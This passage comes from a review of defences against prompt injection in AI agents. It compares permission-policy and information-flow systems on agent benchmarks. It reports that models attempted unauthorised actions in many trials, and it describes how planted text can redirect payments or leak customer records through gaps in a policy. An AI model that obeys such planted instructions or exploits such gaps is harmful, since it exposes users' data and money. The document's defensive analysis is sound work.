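### Permissions an agent can't hold together

The forbidden combinations apply the idea behind Willison's lethal trifecta to individual permissions. A policy sorts permissions into groups and lists which groups an agent may not combine in one session. If it separates sensitive data from outside communication, an agent with permission to read customer records can't also get permission to send email. This is stricter than Willison's test, which allows that pair as long as the agent reads no untrusted content.

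AGENTCAP can check a policy for dangerous pairs of permissions before the policy is used. For a customer service agent with eight permissions, it examined all 28 pairs, found that the policy forbade six, and confirmed that the agent could never hold sensitive data and an outside channel at the same time. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. People writing policies by hand will probably make many such mistakes.

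Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe the rule as covering permissions held concurrently, but don't say whether an expired permission still counts. This is a weakness because a token may last only seconds, while the data it unlocked stays in the model's context. If expired permissions don't count, an agent could read the records and then, once the first token had expired, get permission to send email. To prevent a leak, the rule has to cover everything the agent has read during the session, as Meta's Rule of Two does.

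Even a version with no gaps would not help the overnight support agent, because its job requires the forbidden pair. That agent would have to rely on the recipient check.

### Results on two benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, and on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark with 1,054 attacks. The last column gives the percentage-point drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

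| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | Drop in clean-task utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 |

The researchers ran each condition once, so chance could account for some of the small drops in utility. The 7.2-point drop on AgentDojo amounts to seven tasks, and the 2.0-point drop on InjecAgent's 51 clean cases amounts to one case. The reductions in attack success are much too large to be due to chance.

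Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer, so there was no tool call to block. Others put the attacker's value in an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the policy protected the argument, but the planted value came through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe the last two as gaps in the policy rather than failures of enforcement. That is accurate, but closing those gaps requires somebody to find every dangerous argument and every field an outsider can write to, and to check again whenever a tool changes.

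Each benchmark used the same policies for both models, so the gaps that let attacks through on GPT-4o were still there when GPT-5.4 scored zero. The zeros therefore depend partly on how GPT-5.4 responded to these particular attacks. The study leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Shade succeeded far more often against Opus 5 after better training, and an attacker who learned which arguments a policy left open would probably succeed more often here too.

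The researchers wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and finalised them before the tests. They included no rules against particular attack wordings, which makes the test fairer. But they knew in advance what kinds of task the agent would face, which a company that gives its staff a general assistant does not know.

### Are capability gates authorisation?

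Five months before AGENTCAP, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argued in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that popular software for building agents treats access to a tool as permission for any use of it. A capability gate controls which tools the model can see. If the model can see a refund tool, for example, the software accepts any refund request in the right format. The format check rejects malformed account numbers, but it lets through a refund to an attacker's account as long as the number is well formed. In effect, a model that has read untrusted text authorises its own calls, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

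Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three widely used products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limit which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. Developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an unauthorised account. Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

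This is good evidence about the defaults, but not about how many working agents lack a check. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's hosted server may do more. The demonstration also used a fixed model output, so it doesn't show how often a model would propose such a call. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models that measured this. Cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and flagship models in 19%.

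ScopeGate applies rules that the operator wrote in advance. It checks the tool, compares protected arguments with allowlists, caps amounts of money, and requires a unique key that prevents repeated payments. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, though these had earlier exposed a bug that let a malformed amount past the spending cap. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that had 40 rounds to adapt and could see why ScopeGate had refused each one. This adaptive test was short and used a single attacking model, but it is a more demanding kind of test than AGENTCAP has had.

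Checking an argument's origin answers the criticism in the demonstrated case. If the attacker's account number appears only in planted text, AGENTCAP refuses the call even though the agent has the payment tool and the format is correct. But a value's origin doesn't show whether anyone has permitted its use. If a support worker asks for a refund larger than they are allowed to give, an origin check passes the amount because it comes from a trusted request, while a spending cap would stop it. If an approved supplier's name appears only in planted text, an origin check blocks the payment but an allowlist lets it through. Neither check would catch the agent mixing up two suppliers that the user had named.

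An operator handling payments should therefore want both an allowlist and an origin check. An allowlist is less practical for the support agent because anybody may write in. An origin check suits that agent better, since the policy can trust the sender's address recorded by the mail system and distrust any address in the message body.

Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy should come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the permission for it. But one of the best-known designs deliberately takes at least some of its policy from a model's output.

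### Progent's rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the policy because the right permissions depend on the task. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their arguments. A program then checks every call and refuses any that the rules don't allow. In the May 2026 version of the paper, these first rules alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% with GPT-4o.

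An agent sometimes learns the later steps of a task only while carrying it out. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes wider rules after reading it.

A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, then compares the two policies. Let A(*P*) be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed policy. The change takes effect automatically only if

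A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*),

meaning that *P* already allowed every call that *P*′ allows. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. Limiting Slack posts to the user's own account passes automatically. If one of the recent emails contains planted text and the model proposes to allow outgoing email as well, the solver flags an expansion.

This partly answers Mellafe Zuvic's objection, because a fooled model can't widen its own permissions unnoticed. But the solver can't determine whether an expansion is justified. Alice's list and the planted instruction both arrive by email, so somebody has to judge between them, and people did this badly in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts. These decisions are at least rare in Progent, where only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

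Shi and colleagues also simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. Attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, and careful human review reduced that to zero. They report that Progent substantially reduced the success of an adaptive attack designed to exploit users' mistakes. Like AGENTCAP, Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs, or one that changes only the agent's answer.

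Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found about the same attack success as with AGENTCAP, which implies a rate near 5% rather than 1.0%. Their run included two travel attacks that Progent's released code leaves out, which may explain some of the difference. Progent completed 68% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 78% for AGENTCAP. Under attack, it completed 60%, compared with 75%. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute Progent's lower completion rates to rules that allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated.

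In that comparison, a model wrote Progent's policies on the spot, while researchers who could see the tasks wrote AGENTCAP's. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives Progent handwritten policies too and compares it with APC, another authorisation system. Neither system let any attack through. Under attack, Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for APC. Much of AGENTCAP's lead over Progent therefore probably comes from who wrote the policies.

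### Labels that follow the data

AGENTCAP's origin check covers the arguments that a policy protects. CaMeL and Microsoft's Fides track all the data an agent handles, so they can also restrict what goes into a message.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, but a fixed plan doesn't stop untrusted data from changing a call's arguments. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. A planted message could change the address. CaMeL records each value's sources and who may read it, so a policy can refuse the address just before the call runs.

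By then, the earlier steps have already run, which was *LACUNA*'s objection to such designs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the order of steps and the sources of arguments in the whole plan before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it describes the offending path to the model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it treats loops cautiously. Checks that depend on actual values must also wait until the plan runs.

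Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed Fides, which labels data in two ways. One label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. A policy can then require, for every outgoing message, that

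recipients ⊆ permitted readers of the contents.

This is the protection the overnight support agent most needs. If planted text leads the agent to put one customer's records in a reply to another customer, AGENTCAP's recipient check passes the message because the address is correct. Fides blocks the message if the readers' rule is in force and somebody has labelled the records correctly.

Strict labelling would soon stop an agent from working, because anything the model writes inherits the restrictions on everything it has read. Fides avoids some of this with the same two-model design as CaMeL, storing untrusted results in variables that the main model doesn't read. A policy can limit the second model's answer about a variable to yes or no, so planted text influences at most one bit. Unlike CaMeL, Fides also lets the main model open a variable and change its plan, but this restricts its later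 actions.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against Fides with its policies on. Fides lost far more function than AGENTCAP did. It completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent, and 59% of office tasks, compared with 75%. A stronger model used the variables better, which raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

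Fides doesn't cover information that an observer can infer from the order of an agent's calls. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web tool leaked personal details in much the same way, by spelling them out in the sequence of links.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of labels. Real products often ask for approval before every consequential action, and labels let an agent skip the request when a call clearly follows the rules. The researchers built Prudentia, a successor to Fides in which the model is given the policies and takes them into account when planning. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before each consequential action.

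Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole email instead of approving, for example, ten separate actions based on it. This saves many clicks, but one careless endorsement would let planted text in that email direct everything that follows. In the AgentDojo tests, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop every malicious call that reached them, which seems optimistic given Anthropic's experiment. Developers can already try this approach, since Microsoft announced in May 2026 that Fides was available in its Agent Framework (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*).

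### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo probably makes several of these systems look more practical than they are. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, GitHub work and everyday errands. Every task also includes helpful third-party instructions, such as a notice at checkout that the user must log in first, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions.

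CaMeL let no attack through on these tasks, but it completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent completed 6.7% with GPT-4o and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the same models without a defence completed more than half. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions from a larger set of tools and was blocking almost everything useful by the later steps. They had told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so a product that could consult its user might do better. They didn't test Fides or AGENTCAP.

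AGENTCAP doesn't depend on an initial plan, which should help, but its origin check has a related problem. A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice usually expects it to take the bank details from the invoice. AGENTCAP refuses the payment if the policy treats invoices as untrusted, but lets a forged invoice through if the policy treats them as trusted. The agent could instead look up the account in the company's supplier records. That would work for established suppliers, but somebody would still have to verify the details of each new one.
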